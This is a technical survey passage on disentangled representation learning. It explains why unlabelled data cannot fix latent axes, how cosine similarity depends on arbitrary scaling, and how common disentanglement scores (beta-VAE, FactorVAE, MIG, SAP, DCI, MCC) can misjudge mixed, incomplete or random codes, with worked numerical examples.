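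The theorem rules out a method that works for arbitrary data. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) acknowledges that a method could still succeed on particular data, because real processes may have structure that leads some models to the true factors. In the example, drawing a square from its size and brightness is simpler than first unmixing two scrambled numbers, so a learner that favors simple decoders might find the code that represents size and brightness separately. That preference is an inductive bias, an assumption built into the learner, and it has to suit the data. Partial labels or other extra information can also help identify the true factors. In experiments with more than 12,000 models, Locatello and colleagues found no evidence that the methods of the time reliably identified them without supervision.

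### Similarities that depend on an arbitrary scale

A simpler ambiguity affects cosine similarity, which many applications use to measure how alike two things are. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied linear models of the kind found in recommender systems. Such a model gives a vector to each user and each item, such as a film. It predicts a user's interest in an item using the dot product of their vectors, which is the sum of the products of matching coordinates.

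Suppose a user has the vector (3, 2) and two films have (1, 1) and (1, −1). The predictions are 5 and 1, and the cosine similarity of the films is 0. If we multiply the films' first coordinate by 10 and divide the user's by 10, the predictions stay the same, but the films, now at (10, 1) and (10, −1), have a cosine similarity of 0.98. If we instead divide the films' first coordinate by 10 and multiply the user's by 10, the predictions again stay the same, but the similarity is −0.98. The model's predictions are therefore compatible with the films being almost identical, unrelated or nearly opposite.

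The penalty that training uses to keep the weights small determines whether this freedom to rescale remains. Steck and colleagues compared two common penalties. The first applies to the product of the model's two weight matrices. Rescaling does not change that product, so every scale is equally good. When the model has as many latent dimensions as items, one permitted scale gives every pair of different items a similarity of exactly zero. The second penalty applies to the user vectors and the item vectors separately. It makes the solution unique up to rotation, which does not change cosines. Steck and colleagues note that it is still unclear whether these unique similarities are the best ones for meaning. They proved their results only for linear models, but they expect similar or worse problems in deep networks.

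*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies that the training objective is at fault. If training forces every item vector to have length 1, as it does in several widely used methods, rescaling an axis would usually break that constraint. Normalising the vectors afterwards does not help, because the arbitrary scale has already affected their directions. The argument is sound for large collections of items in varied positions, but Bouhsine's proof does not account for special arrangements, such as the two films shrunk to length 1. Multiplying their squared coordinates by 1.5 on the first axis and 0.5 on the second keeps both lengths at 1 but raises their similarity from 0 to 0.5.

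### What architecture and training settle

Bouhsine's reply applies more widely. A trained network has one particular set of coordinates, and its architecture and training favour some sets over others.

Part of the preference comes from the activation function, the nonlinear step between layers. ReLU, a common choice, sets negative numbers to zero in each coordinate separately. Multiplying a unit's input by a positive number c multiplies its output by c, and the next layer can divide by c again. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey et al., 2022) works out which linear changes pass through various activation functions in this way. For ReLU, as the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) explains, they are only reorderings and positive rescalings of the units. Rotations are generally excluded because they would produce negative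 numbers, which ReLU units cannot output, so the network would need an extra linear step to hold the rotated vectors. Individual units are therefore a reasonable place to look for structure, though they may not match anything people recognise.

In a variational autoencoder, the prior partly determines the coordinates. *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces* (Kalinin, 2026) shows that an affine change of the latent coordinates affects only the Kullback–Leibler penalty, not reconstruction. At the optimum of an ideally trained model, the codes, including the encoder's noise, have mean 0 and variance 1 along each axis, which rules out a code with z₁ = 100s. But a prior that is the same in every direction does not distinguish the tidy code from the rotated one.

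Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, identified why training favours the tidy code over a rotated one. In the standard design, the encoder's cloud for an image can have a different spread along each axis, but it cannot tilt. Suppose one unit of size changes the pixels ten times as much as one unit of brightness, and the two changes are orthogonal, meaning that neither contains any part of the other. With the tidy code, the encoder can use a narrow spread for size, where errors change the pixels most, and a wider one for brightness, which keeps the penalty down. After a 45-degree rotation, an error along either axis changes the size, so both spreads have to be narrow and the penalty is higher.

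When both spreads are small compared with the prior, the penalty for a fixed reconstruction error grows with half the logarithm of the product of the squared sensitivities along the two axes. That product is 100 × 1 for the tidy code and 50.5 × 50.5 for the rotated one, so the rotated code's penalty is about 1.6 higher per image. Training would therefore favour the tidy code, but only because size and brightness affect the pixels by different amounts; if their effects were equal, both codes would have the same penalty. Kalinin likewise warns that regions can line up with the latent axes even when those axes don't separate physical factors.

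### What a test must control for

How much a test must control for depends on what the researcher claims. For claims about a model's input-output function, Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, requires the measurement to stay the same under every change of coordinates that the architecture permits and that preserves the function. Karasan applied this criterion to five small language models by rotating their hidden vectors and adjusting the neighbouring weights to compensate.

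The measurement under test counts how many directions in a passage's hidden vectors carry more variance than chance would produce. It estimates the chance level by shuffling the values within each coordinate, so the result depends on the axes. In the median comparison, the rotation changed the count for 79% of passages. The changes were mostly small, typically 2 on counts of nearly 40, but they affected a score used to judge whether a passage contains the evidence needed to answer a question, and 26% of those verdicts changed. Repeating the shuffles with a new random seed and no rotation changed none of 1,200 verdicts, so randomness in the shuffles does not explain the changes. Scores built from dot products between vectors stayed the same under rotation and distinguished the passages about as well.

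A measurement can formally fail the criterion and still be fairly stable. *The Information Geometry of Representation Formation* (2026) tracked how a small network's hidden vectors moved during ten training runs. Rescaling each unit by a factor between 0.5 and 2, with compensation, changed the measured crookedness of the path by only 2.4% on average. It is therefore worth reporting how much a measurement changes under rescaling, as well as whether it changes.

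Karasan's criterion is too strict for a claim about one trained model. If someone claims that training has gathered the dogs in one part of this network's latent space, a stretched copy with the same outputs doesn't refute the claim, because training did not produce that copy. The researcher should instead compare the network with others trained from different random starting points, to see whether the arrangement recurs, and with an untrained network, because random layers already have some structure. The researcher also has to choose the layer, the distance measure and any rescaling before seeing the results, to avoid picking coordinates that give a preferred answer.

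One way to fix the scale is whitening, which Cain recommends. It transforms the latent vectors so that they have variance 1 in every direction and no correlation between coordinates. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the original vectors, the squared distance between u and v after whitening is

(u − v)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (u − v).

An invertible linear map A turns Σ into AΣAᵀ, and A cancels out of this distance, so the distance is the same under every invertible linear reparametrisation. However, it gives directions with very little variation as much weight as those with a lot. In Cain's network for digits, the variances ranged from about 0.015 to 36.6, so whitening magnified the direction with the least variance about 49 times relative to the one with the most, whether it carried a concept or only noise.

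## What do disentanglement scores measure?

A latent space is disentangled, in the sense used here, if each coordinate carries information about at most one factor of variation. A disentanglement score measures how well the learned axes, without any rotation, match a list of known factors, such as size and brightness. The tidy code for the squares should therefore score high and its rotated copy low, even though a decoder can produce the same pictures from either.

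*Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012) proposed that a representation should separate the factors that produce the data. In a photograph, these include light sources, shapes and materials, which interact, as when one object's shadow falls across another. The factors tend to change independently, and only a few change from one moment to the next, which might help a learner to separate them. This aim differs from learning invariant features, which discards some factors. A network that recognises dogs in any light can discard the lighting, but a later task might need it. Since it is often hard to know in advance which factors will matter, the paper recommended separating as many as possible and discarding as little information as is practical. *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) adds that a simple map should recover each factor from the representation, ideally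 using only a few of its elements. Several later scores measure how closely a representation meets this condition.

### The β-VAE

Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, pursued the aim without labels by adding one number to the variational autoencoder. Their model maximises

E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

With β = 1 this is the ordinary VAE objective, and the β-VAE uses a larger value. The formula comes from the constrained problem of reconstructing the images as well as possible while keeping the divergence from the prior below a fixed limit. A larger β corresponds to a tighter limit, so the code can hold less information about each image. Higgins and colleagues expected this restriction to make the model find the most efficient code, which should represent the factors separately if independent factors generated the data.

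Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, made the explanation more precise. They split the penalty, averaged over all images, into three parts:

I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ ∏ⱼ q(zⱼ)) + Σⱼ KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ)),

where q(z) is the distribution of codes over the whole dataset. The first part is the information a code carries about its image. The second, the total correlation, measures how strongly the coordinates depend on one another and is zero only if they are independent. The third measures how far each coordinate's distribution is from its prior.

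Raising β puts more weight on all three parts. Chen and colleagues attributed the β-VAE's success to the penalty on total correlation, and a model that penalised only this part more heavily gave a better trade-off between disentanglement and fit to the data. *Disentangling by Factorising* (Kim and Mnih, 2018) independently proposed an equivalent penalty in a model called FactorVAE. Kim and Mnih attributed the β-VAE's main drawback, blurred reconstructions, to the first part, which penalises information about the image. If β is too high, the code no longer holds enough information to recover the factors at all.

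For the squares, this explanation holds for some distributions of size and brightness but not others. If both are uniformly distributed, the total correlation is 0 for the tidy code and about 0.31 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms) for the code rotated by 45 degrees, so the penalty is lower for the tidy code. If both follow the same normal distribution, the total correlation is 0 for both codes. Any preference for the tidy code must then come from something else, such as the encoder's inability to tilt its clouds, which Rolínek and colleagues identified. Kim and Mnih add that an encoder that ignores its input also has a total correlation of 0, so independent coordinates are useful only if they carry information.

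### Datasets in which every factor is known

At first, researchers judged disentanglement by looking at latent traversals. Kim and Mnih considered this too slow and subjective for comparing methods, because someone would have to inspect many traversals for many images and training runs. Computing a numerical score requires knowing the true factors of each image, and the simplest way to know them is to generate the images with a program.

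Higgins and colleagues did this for the dataset now known as dSprites. It contains 737,280 black-and-white images of a single object, each 64 by 64 pixels. There is one image for every combination of 3 shapes (heart, oval and square), 6 sizes, 40 rotations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions. 3D Shapes, a later dataset, has 480,000 colour images of one object in a room. Its six factors are the hues of the floor, wall and object (10 values each), the object's size (8) and shape (4), and the viewing angle (15). Because both datasets contain every combination exactly once, the factors are statistically independent, and a researcher can hold one factor fixed while varying all the others.

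### Scores that hold a factor fixed

*Measuring Disentanglement* (Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues, 2022) sorts the scores that use known factors into three families. Intervention-based scores measure which coordinates of the code stay constant when a factor is held fixed, information-based scores use mutual information, and predictor-based scores use a model trained to predict the factors from the code.

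Higgins and colleagues introduced an intervention-based score along with the β-VAE:

1. Choose a factor at random, such as size.
2. Generate pairs of images that agree on this factor and differ at random on the others.
3. Encode both images of each pair and take the absolute difference in every latent coordinate.
4. Average these differences over the pairs to get one vector, labelled with the chosen factor.
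5. Repeat many times, and train a linear classifier to predict the chosen factor from the vector.

The β-VAE score is the classifier's accuracy on new vectors. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) used 64 pairs for each vector, 10,000 vectors for training and 5,000 for testing. For the tidy code with uniform factors, fixing size gives average differences of about (0, 0.67), and fixing brightness gives about (0.67, 0), so the classifier easily separates the two cases. After a 45-degree rotation, both cases give about (0.47, 0.47), and the classifier's accuracy is no better than chance.

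On dSprites, the β-VAE with β = 4 scored 99.2% and the ordinary VAE scored 61.6%. An untrained VAE scored 44.1%, so a score near that level is not evidence of learning. Principal component analysis, which is not designed to find factors, scored 84.9%.

Kim and Mnih objected that a linear classifier can combine several coordinates, so a factor need not have one of its own. They also found that the accuracy can be 100% when a model has missed one factor entirely. Their FactorVAE score uses a simpler classifier. It again fixes one factor in a batch of images, but then finds the single coordinate that varies least, after dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation over the data so that scale has no effect. *Hyperprior Induced Unsupervised Disentanglement of Latent Representations* (2018) writes out the remaining steps. A table V records in Vᵢⱼ how many batches had factor j fixed and coordinate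 i varying least. For each new batch n, with fixed factor kₙ and least-varying coordinate dₙ, the classifier picks the factor with the most votes in row dₙ. The score is its accuracy over N new batches:

(1/N) Σₙ 1(kₙ = argmaxⱼ V(dₙ, j)),

where 1(·) is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Suppose coordinate 1 varied least in 380 batches with fixed size and in 30 with fixed brightness. Whenever coordinate 1 varies least in a new batch, the classifier then answers "size".

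### The mutual information gap

Chen and colleagues wanted a score without a classifier, whose settings can affect the result. Their mutual information gap (MIG) first computes how much information each coordinate zⱼ carries about each factor vₖ. For each factor it then subtracts the second-highest value from the highest, and divides by the factor's entropy H(vₖ), which is the most information that any coordinate could carry about it:

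MIG = (1/K) Σₖ [I(z*; vₖ) − I(z°; vₖ)] / H(vₖ).

Here K is the number of factors, z* is the most informative coordinate for factor vₖ, and z° is the second most informative. In dSprites, for example, size has six equally common values, so its entropy is log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits. If the best coordinate carried 2.0 bits about size and the next carried 0.4, size would contribute (2.0 − 0.4)/2.58, or 0.62.

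The subtraction lowers the score when several coordinates share the information about a factor, as in a rotated code, or when two coordinates both carry all of it, as in a redundant code. Researchers usually estimate mutual information by sorting the values into bins and counting, and Carbonneau and colleagues warn that the estimate changes with the width of the bins.

The gap compares coordinates for one factor at a time, so it does not show whether a coordinate also carries other factors. Suppose squares are either small or large and either dim or bright. A single coordinate with four values could record both facts while a second coordinate stayed constant. The gap would be 1 for both factors, although one coordinate carries everything. Do and Tran (2019), in *Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations*, therefore proposed a variant, JEMMIG, in which lower is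 better:

H(z*, v) − I(z*; v) + I(z°; v).

The first two terms together equal the uncertainty about the coordinate once the factor is known, plus the uncertainty about the factor once the coordinate is known. The four-valued coordinate scores 1 bit for size, because knowing the size doesn't determine the brightness. A coordinate that encodes only size scores 0.

### Scores from predictors: SAP and DCI

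The separated attribute predictability score (SAP) uses the same gap but computes it from predictions. For a continuous factor i, Sᵢⱼ is the share of the factor's variance explained by a linear regression on coordinate j alone. For a categorical factor, Sᵢⱼ is the accuracy of a decision tree instead. SAP subtracts the second-highest Sᵢⱼ from the highest for each factor, then averages these differences over the factors. If we rotate the tidy code by 30 degrees, one coordinate explains 75% of the variance in size and the other 25%, so SAP falls from 1 to 0.5.

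Eastwood and Williams proposed in 2018 to report three numbers instead of one, for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness (DCI). Their method trains a model to predict each factor from all the coordinates, then reads off how much the model relied on each coordinate. The model can be a lasso, which is a linear regression with a penalty that pushes small weights to zero, or a random forest, which averages many decision trees. The result is an importance matrix R with one row per coordinate and one column per factor. For example:

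| | Size | Brightness |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| z₂ | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Disentanglement comes from the rows. Divide each row by its sum to get shares p, and compute

D = 1 + Σ p log p,

with the number of factors as the base of the logarithm. D is 1 if a coordinate matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all. The first row scores 1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.53, and the second scores 0.28. The overall figure weights each row by its share of the total importance. Both rows sum to 1 here, so it is the plain average, 0.40.

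Completeness applies the same formula to the columns, with the number of coordinates as the base of the logarithm. The size column sums to 1.1, so its shares are 0.82 and 0.18, and it scores 0.32. The brightness column sums to 0.9, so its shares are 0.11 and 0.89, and it scores 0.50. The average completeness is 0.41.

The two averages nearly agree only because this matrix is close to symmetric. If a third coordinate duplicates the first in a perfect code, the rows become (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). Each coordinate still encodes only one factor, so disentanglement is 1. But size now depends equally on two of the three coordinates, so its completeness is only 0.37 and the average drops to 0.68. The four-valued coordinate from the MIG example gives the rows (1, 1) and (0, 0), so completeness is 1 and disentanglement is 0.

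Informativeness measures how accurately the model predicts the factors. Carbonneau and colleagues score it as 1 − 6 · MSE, where MSE is the mean squared error and the factors are scaled to run from 0 to 1. They multiply by 6 because the mean squared difference between two independent uniform variables on that range is 1/6. A rotated code can have perfect informativeness and a disentanglement score of 0.

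Carbonneau and colleagues call these three properties modularity (one factor per coordinate), compactness (one coordinate per factor) and explicitness (the code keeps all the information about the factors). They recommend measuring each property separately for each factor, because an average can hide a factor that the model has missed. MIG and SAP reward compactness, so neither can replace a measure of modularity.

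### The mean correlation coefficient

Research on identifiability looks for conditions under which a learner is guaranteed to recover the true factors up to harmless changes, such as reordering and rescaling. It often uses a score outside these three families, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). To compute it, take the absolute correlation between every factor and every coordinate, pair each factor with a different coordinate so that the total is as large as possible, and average over the M pairs:

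MCC = max over π of (1/M) Σᵢ |corr(vᵢ, z_π(i))|,

where π runs over the possible pairings. The choice of pairing makes the order of the coordinates irrelevant, and correlations do not change with scale. Rank correlations also allow each axis to stretch unevenly, as long as it keeps its order. Where a theorem guarantees the factors only up to a linear mixture, researchers may first fit a linear map from the code to the factors, and rotation then no longer lowers the score.

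The same code can score very differently on these scales. The table gives the scores of the tidy code and two rotations of it, for two independent factors with equal variance. The DCI rows assume a lasso with a negligible penalty.

| Score | Tidy code | Rotated 30° | Rotated 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE score | 1 | 1 | 0.5 (guessing) |
| FactorVAE score | 1 | 1 | 0.5 (guessing) |
| MIG | 1 | depends on the bins | 0 |
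| SAP | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| DCI disentanglement | 1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| DCI completeness | 1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| DCI informativeness | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MCC | 1 | 0.87 | 0.71 |

At 30 degrees, fixing size still makes one coordinate vary less than the other, which is enough for the intervention-based classifiers. The lasso recovers size only by using both coordinates, with weights of 0.87 and 0.5, which DCI scores as almost complete mixing. With two factors, a respectable-sounding MCC of 0.71 can mean that each coordinate mixes them equally.

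### A definition through symmetries

Some factors do not fit on a single axis. A rotation of 359 degrees looks almost the same as one of 0 degrees, but a coordinate that runs from 0 to 360 puts them at opposite ends. Two coordinates, the cosine and sine of the angle, avoid the jump by placing the rotations on a circle. Higgins and colleagues found that their β-VAE encoded rotation in dSprites in roughly this way. Hue is also circular in the theory of conceptual spaces, so a latent space that followed the theory would need two coordinates for each hue factor in 3D Shapes.

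Carbonneau and colleagues scored a perfect code of this kind, which stored each of four angles as its cosine and sine. Its MIG was 0.0, while DCI with a random forest gave it 1.0 for disentanglement and 0.7 for completeness. They conclude that modularity matters more in practice than compactness, because a modular code can use as many coordinates as a factor requires.

In 2018, Higgins and several co-authors proposed a definition that builds in this freedom. It starts from transformations of the world instead of factor values. Turning a heart by 9 degrees is a transformation that we can repeat and reverse, and the 40 possible turns form what mathematicians call a group. If shapes that leave the image on one side reappear on the other, horizontal shifts form a second group and vertical shifts a third. Let f(w) be the code for a state w of the world. The definition requires that each transformation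 g have a counterpart in the latent space, with

f(g·w) = g·f(w),

so that transforming the scene and then encoding it gives the same result as encoding it and then transforming the code. It also requires that the latent space divide into independent parts, each of which only one of the groups affects. Do and Tran state this second condition informally and find the definition less convenient than their own for designing models and metrics. A stricter version requires every transformation to act on the code as a matrix. The cosine–sine code meets this version, because a turn of 9 degrees multiplies the pair by the same rotation matrix wherever it starts.

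The scores described above compare factor values with latent values. None of them tests the equation, because none checks whether the same change to the scene always acts on the code in the same way. For instance, MIG would stay the same if a code placed the 40 rotations around its circle in random order, because mutual information does not depend on the order of a factor's values. MIG, SAP, completeness and MCC are also lower when a factor occupies two coordinates, which the definition allows. DCI disentanglement is closer to the definition because it does not penalise a code for using several coordinates per factor.

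The definition also has limits. Size in dSprites has a largest value, so "grow by one step" has no result for the largest heart. Changing a heart into an oval is also not an obvious symmetry.

### Who chose the factors

Every score in this section compares a code with a list of factors that somebody wrote down. The program behind dSprites places each shape by horizontal and vertical position, but distance and direction from the centre would describe the same images. People understand both descriptions. A model with one coordinate for distance and another for direction would score poorly against the existing labels but well against labels for distance and direction. Higgins and colleagues found that the β-VAE's position coordinates lined up with the horizontal and vertical axes. They called such agreement with human intuition very common in their experiments but not guaranteed.

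Researchers can also change the list of factors without changing the images. Chen and colleagues scored dSprites on size, rotation and position and treated shape as noise, so their results do not show whether shape had its own coordinate. Do and Tran make a related criticism of DCI, that a coordinate can predict one listed factor perfectly, predict no other, and still carry information about something nobody listed. Their own condition for full interpretability, I(z; y) = H(z) = H(y), means that coordinate z and concept y determine each other completely. This rules out the extra information, but people must still define the concepts first.

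The listed factors are rarely independent outside artificial datasets. Carbonneau and colleagues give the example of fruit, where type and colour are different ideas but knowing one helps predict the other. A coordinate that recorded only the type would also carry information about colour, which would lower its modularity score. Kim and Mnih note that human labels can be inconsistent or omit factors that people find hard to identify. There may be no agreed list of factors for text, whose generative features Zhang and colleagues describe as poorly defined.

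## Does a high disentanglement score show that the true factors were found?

A high disentanglement score is sound evidence that a model has found the true factors only if codes that separate the factors score high and codes that mix or lose them score low. Several common scores fail one of these conditions, and some fail both. Papers still often report a single score and treat a high value as evidence that the true factors were found.

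### Twelve thousand models

Locatello and colleagues ran the first large comparison, in the same paper where they proved that unlabelled data cannot determine the axes. They trained six kinds of variational autoencoder, including the β-VAE and FactorVAE, on seven image datasets, four of them versions of dSprites. They tried six penalty strengths for each method and repeated every combination with 50 random seeds, which determine a network's starting weights and other chance elements of training. This produced 12,600 models, all with the same architecture and ten latent coordinates.

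On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. A lucky run with a poor setting could therefore score higher than an unlucky run with a good one, so a high score from a single run is weak evidence that the method is good.

Locatello and colleagues also tested whether a setting that worked well in one case would work in others. They picked the setting with the highest score for one seed and compared it with a randomly chosen model. With a new seed but the same dataset and score, the picked setting did at least as well as the random model 80.7% of the time. This fell to 59.3% on a different dataset, and to 54.9%, little better than chance, when the score was also different. Quantities that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error, did not reliably identify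 the good models either.

Five of the six scores in the study, all except Modularity, ranked the models similarly on dSprites and two of its variants, but they agreed only mildly on the other datasets. The β-VAE and FactorVAE scores agreed closely with each other, as did the mutual information gap (MIG) and DCI disentanglement. The study used small models and simple images, so its percentages are now mostly of historical interest. But if two scores rank the same models differently, at least one of them is a poor guide to what the other measures.

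### Codes that fool the scores

Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2019), in *How to Not Measure Disentanglement*, looked for codes that the scores misjudge. One of their examples has three independent factors, a, b and c, and three coordinates:

- 0.5a + 0.4b + 0.5c
- 0.4a + 0.5b + 0.5c
- 0.4a + 0.4b + 0.6c

Every coordinate mixes all three factors, and the first depends equally on a and c. The FactorVAE score is still a perfect 1, because it depends only on which coordinate varies least when one factor is fixed. The first coordinate varies slightly less than the others when a is fixed, the second when b is fixed, and the third when c is fixed.

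DCI disentanglement can be too high for a poor code and too low for a good one. In one example, the first coordinate has an importance of 1 for the first factor and 0 for the second, while the second coordinate has importances of 0.01 and 0.09. The code hardly captures the second factor, but it scores 0.957 because the weak coordinate gets only an eleventh of the weight in the average. In another example, there are eleven factors and eleven coordinates, and each coordinate has 80% of its importance on its own factor and 2% on each of the other ten. Most people would call this a good code, but it scores 0.6. If the same 20% fell on a single other factor, the score would be 0.79, so the formula penalizes the same amount of leakage more when it is spread over many factors.

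SAP relies on linear regression for continuous factors, so it can give a low score to a perfectly separated code. Sepliarskaia and colleagues measured a SAP of only 0.32 for a code in which each coordinate was the fifteenth power of one factor, even though each coordinate determined its factor completely and contained no other information. They concluded that only MIG, judged by its own aim of one coordinate per factor, gave high scores to good codes and low scores to bad ones.

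Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics*, found two faults that also affect MIG. The first is in how scores match coordinates to factors. Suppose a model encodes pictures of blue squares, blue circles, yellow squares and yellow circles. One coordinate is 0 for every blue square, 1 for every yellow circle, and 0 or 1 at random for the rest, so it predicts both colour and shape with 75% accuracy. A second coordinate is pure noise. Most scores match each factor separately to its best coordinate, so they use the first coordinate for both. If the second coordinate improves until it predicts shape with 70% accuracy, the code is closer to having one coordinate per factor, but MIG, SAP and DCI all go down. Mahon and colleagues instead match all the factors at once and require a different coordinate for each, as the mean correlation coefficient (MCC)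 also does.

The second fault is that many scores measure coordinates one at a time. Suppose two coordinates are each 0 or 1 at random, and a factor is 1 exactly when they differ. Neither coordinate alone carries any information about the factor, but together they determine it. If a third coordinate also encodes the factor directly, most scores will detect that coordinate but miss the hidden copy in the first two. Mahon and colleagues propose a knockout test, in which they remove the coordinate matched to the factor, train a small network to predict the factor from all the others, and measure how far accuracy falls. Accuracy should fall a long way if the code is well separated. They report finding such hidden copies in trained models.

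### Testing the scores on codes with known quality

Individual counterexamples show that a score can fail, but not under what conditions. Joshi and colleagues tried to work out those conditions, and first checked which scores researchers use. Of 62 papers from 2020 to 2025 on recovering hidden factors, 25 used MCC, nine used R² and two used DCI. R² here is the share of the factors' variance that a regression on the whole code explains in samples not used to fit it.

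Joshi and colleagues drew random values for the factors, typically five factors and 1,000 samples, and computed each code from those values with a formula instead of training an encoder. Some formulas only rescaled or bent each factor. Others mixed the factors, dropped some, added surplus coordinates or ignored the factors. The researchers knew the quality of each code in advance, so any misleading result was a fault in the score, not the result of training.

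They set out four requirements for a trustworthy score:

1. It depends on the code and not on how strongly the factors correlate with one another.
2. It is 1 if the code recovers every factor that can vary freely, and lower if any such factor is missing.
3. It stays the same if the code gains surplus coordinates while recovering the same factors equally well.
4. It is close to 0 for a code that has nothing to do with the factors.

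None of the scores they examined met all four criteria. MIG, the one that had passed the 2019 tests, failed the first three and fell below 1 even for a perfect code with independent factors.

### Correlated factors

Take two factors, a and b, each with variance 1, and let ρ be the correlation between them. The code has two coordinates, 0.6a + 0.4b and 0.4a + 0.6b. From the general formula that Joshi and colleagues derive, the correlation between the first coordinate and a is

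(0.6 + 0.4ρ) / √(0.52 + 0.48ρ).

The second coordinate has the same correlation with b, so the MCC equals that correlation. With independent factors it is 0.6/0.721, or 0.83. With ρ = 0.9 it is 0.96/0.976, or 0.98, although the mixing is the same. When a and b nearly always rise and fall together, a coordinate that follows one of them also follows the other. The MCC of this code is lowest, about 0.75, at ρ = −0.67, and approaches 1 as ρ approaches either 1 or −1. In the experiments, mixed codes reached an MCC of 0.97.

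The other two scores differ widely on the same code. A linear predictor recovers a as three times the first coordinate minus twice the second, whatever the correlation. R² is therefore 1, and DCI disentanglement, computed from weights in the ratio 3 to 2, is 0.03. DCI does not change with the correlation in this example, but Joshi and colleagues found that it drops to nearly zero with even moderate mixing, which makes a mixed code hard to distinguish from a useless one. DCI can also be lower for a perfect code when factors are related, because the predictor may use one factor's coordinate to help predict another.

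R² stays high regardless of how the factors correlate, because a regression can undo their mixing in the latent space. A high R² therefore doesn't show that the latent space separates the factors.

Correlation between factors also limits how well independent coordinates can match them, which matters for methods such as the β-VAE that push coordinates towards independence. Łazęcka and Szczurek (2026), in *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning*, studied this limit for codes that can be changed by any invertible linear map. Suppose a code fully contains two labelled properties that have a correlation of 0.9. If each coordinate is free to match its own property, both can reach a correlation of 1 with their properties. If the coordinates must be uncorrelated with each other, their formulas give a best average correlation of 0.85. If each coordinate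 must instead be uncorrelated with the *other* property, the best average is 0.44. They prove that the three cases always come in this order, with ties only in special cases. A method that makes its coordinates independent may therefore miss the factors even if training goes perfectly.

### Missing factors and surplus coordinates

Suppose there are ten independent factors and the code contains a perfect copy of just one. MCC is 1 because it averages only over matched pairs, and there is only one pair. R² is about 0.1, which correctly reflects the nine missing factors.

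Results for DCI disentanglement conflict. Joshi and colleagues report a perfect score with nine of ten factors lost, and prove that this happens with unlimited data. A factor that the code does not contain has no importance for any coordinate, so it drops out of the weighted average. This is the extreme form of the 0.957 example from 2019. But in their experiment with 1,000 samples, the score fell steadily as they removed factors. This is probably because importances from tree-based predictors usually add up to 1, even for a factor the predictor cannot predict, and these meaningless values then count as mixing. In practice, the score may be high or low when factors are missing, depending on how the software calculates importance. DCI's companion score, informativeness, does fall when factors are missing, so researchers should report the two together.

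A code can leave out a factor without losing information if the factors it keeps determine the missing one. Joshi and colleagues give the example of an electrical circuit with four measurable quantities: temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Temperature determines resistance, and voltage is current times resistance, so a code that holds only temperature and current has lost nothing. In the experiments, R² and DCI did not penalise the omission when the missing factor depended on a single other factor, such as being its cube. When it depended on two others jointly, as voltage does, every score either penalised the omission or, like MCC, could not have registered a real loss either.

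Extra coordinates distort different scores in different ways. When each factor was spread over several coordinates, as with the sine and cosine of an angle, MCC fell from about 0.85 with two coordinates per factor to about 0.65 with ten, although the code still determined every factor. DCI disentanglement stayed near 1, as it should. But when every coordinate was a linear mixture of factors, DCI disentanglement rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 times as many coordinates as factors to about 0.80 with ten times as many. With so many mixtures, a few probably lie close to a single factor by chance, and the predictor relies on those.

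The paper's overview describes R² as robust to surplus coordinates, but its results table marks R² as failing. In the experiment, R² fell sharply for codes that transformed each factor nonlinearly and added nonlinear combinations of several factors. The experiment is stronger evidence than the overview, so R² is reliable with surplus coordinates only when the relation between code and factors is close to linear.

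### Random codes

The last requirement concerns codes that are pure noise. With n samples, the correlation between two unrelated variables is rarely exactly zero; it varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. MCC looks through m coordinates for the best match to each factor, so it picks out the largest of these accidents. Joshi and colleagues show that the expected score grows roughly as

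√(2 log m / n),

with the natural logarithm. For 1,000 codes and 100 samples this is √(13.8/100), or about 0.37, for a code that contains nothing.

The scores they observed were much higher than the formula predicts. With half as many codes as samples, random codes had an MCC of 0.83, compared with a predicted 0.48. They attribute the gap to the formula being a poor approximation for such small numbers.

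They also conclude that the ratio m/n governs the problem and advise against trusting MCC when it exceeds 0.1. Their formula doesn't quite support this rule. Their printed predictions all match ten codes and between 10 and 100 samples, so the ratio changed only because the number of samples did. The formula predicts a score of 0.68 for ten codes and ten samples, where the ratio is 1, but only 0.37 for 1,000 codes and 100 samples, where the ratio is 10. The number of samples affects the score far more than the number of codes does. It is therefore safer to follow their other advice and score randomly generated codes with the same numbers of coordinates, factors and samples.

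R² stayed close to zero for random codes at every size tested, because a regression fitted to noise predicts new samples poorly. DCI disentanglement was moderately inflated when there were few samples.

All these codes came from formulas, so the study shows which errors are possible but not how common they are in trained models. It also does not cover discrete factors, such as shape, or encoders with random outputs.

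### What makes the factors recoverable

A trustworthy score still needs something to find. Unlabelled, unordered data cannot determine the factors without further assumptions, but several kinds of additional information can. The squares of varying size and brightness show how each one helps:

- **Auxiliary labels.** Suppose each picture comes with a label, such as the time of day, and the distributions of size and brightness change with it in different ways. A rotated code that matches the data at one time of day will usually fail at another. The identifiable VAE, which builds such labels into its prior, recovers the factors up to simple transformations under further assumptions.
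- **Paired observations.** If two pictures differ only in brightness, one coordinate changes in the tidy code and both change in the rotated one.
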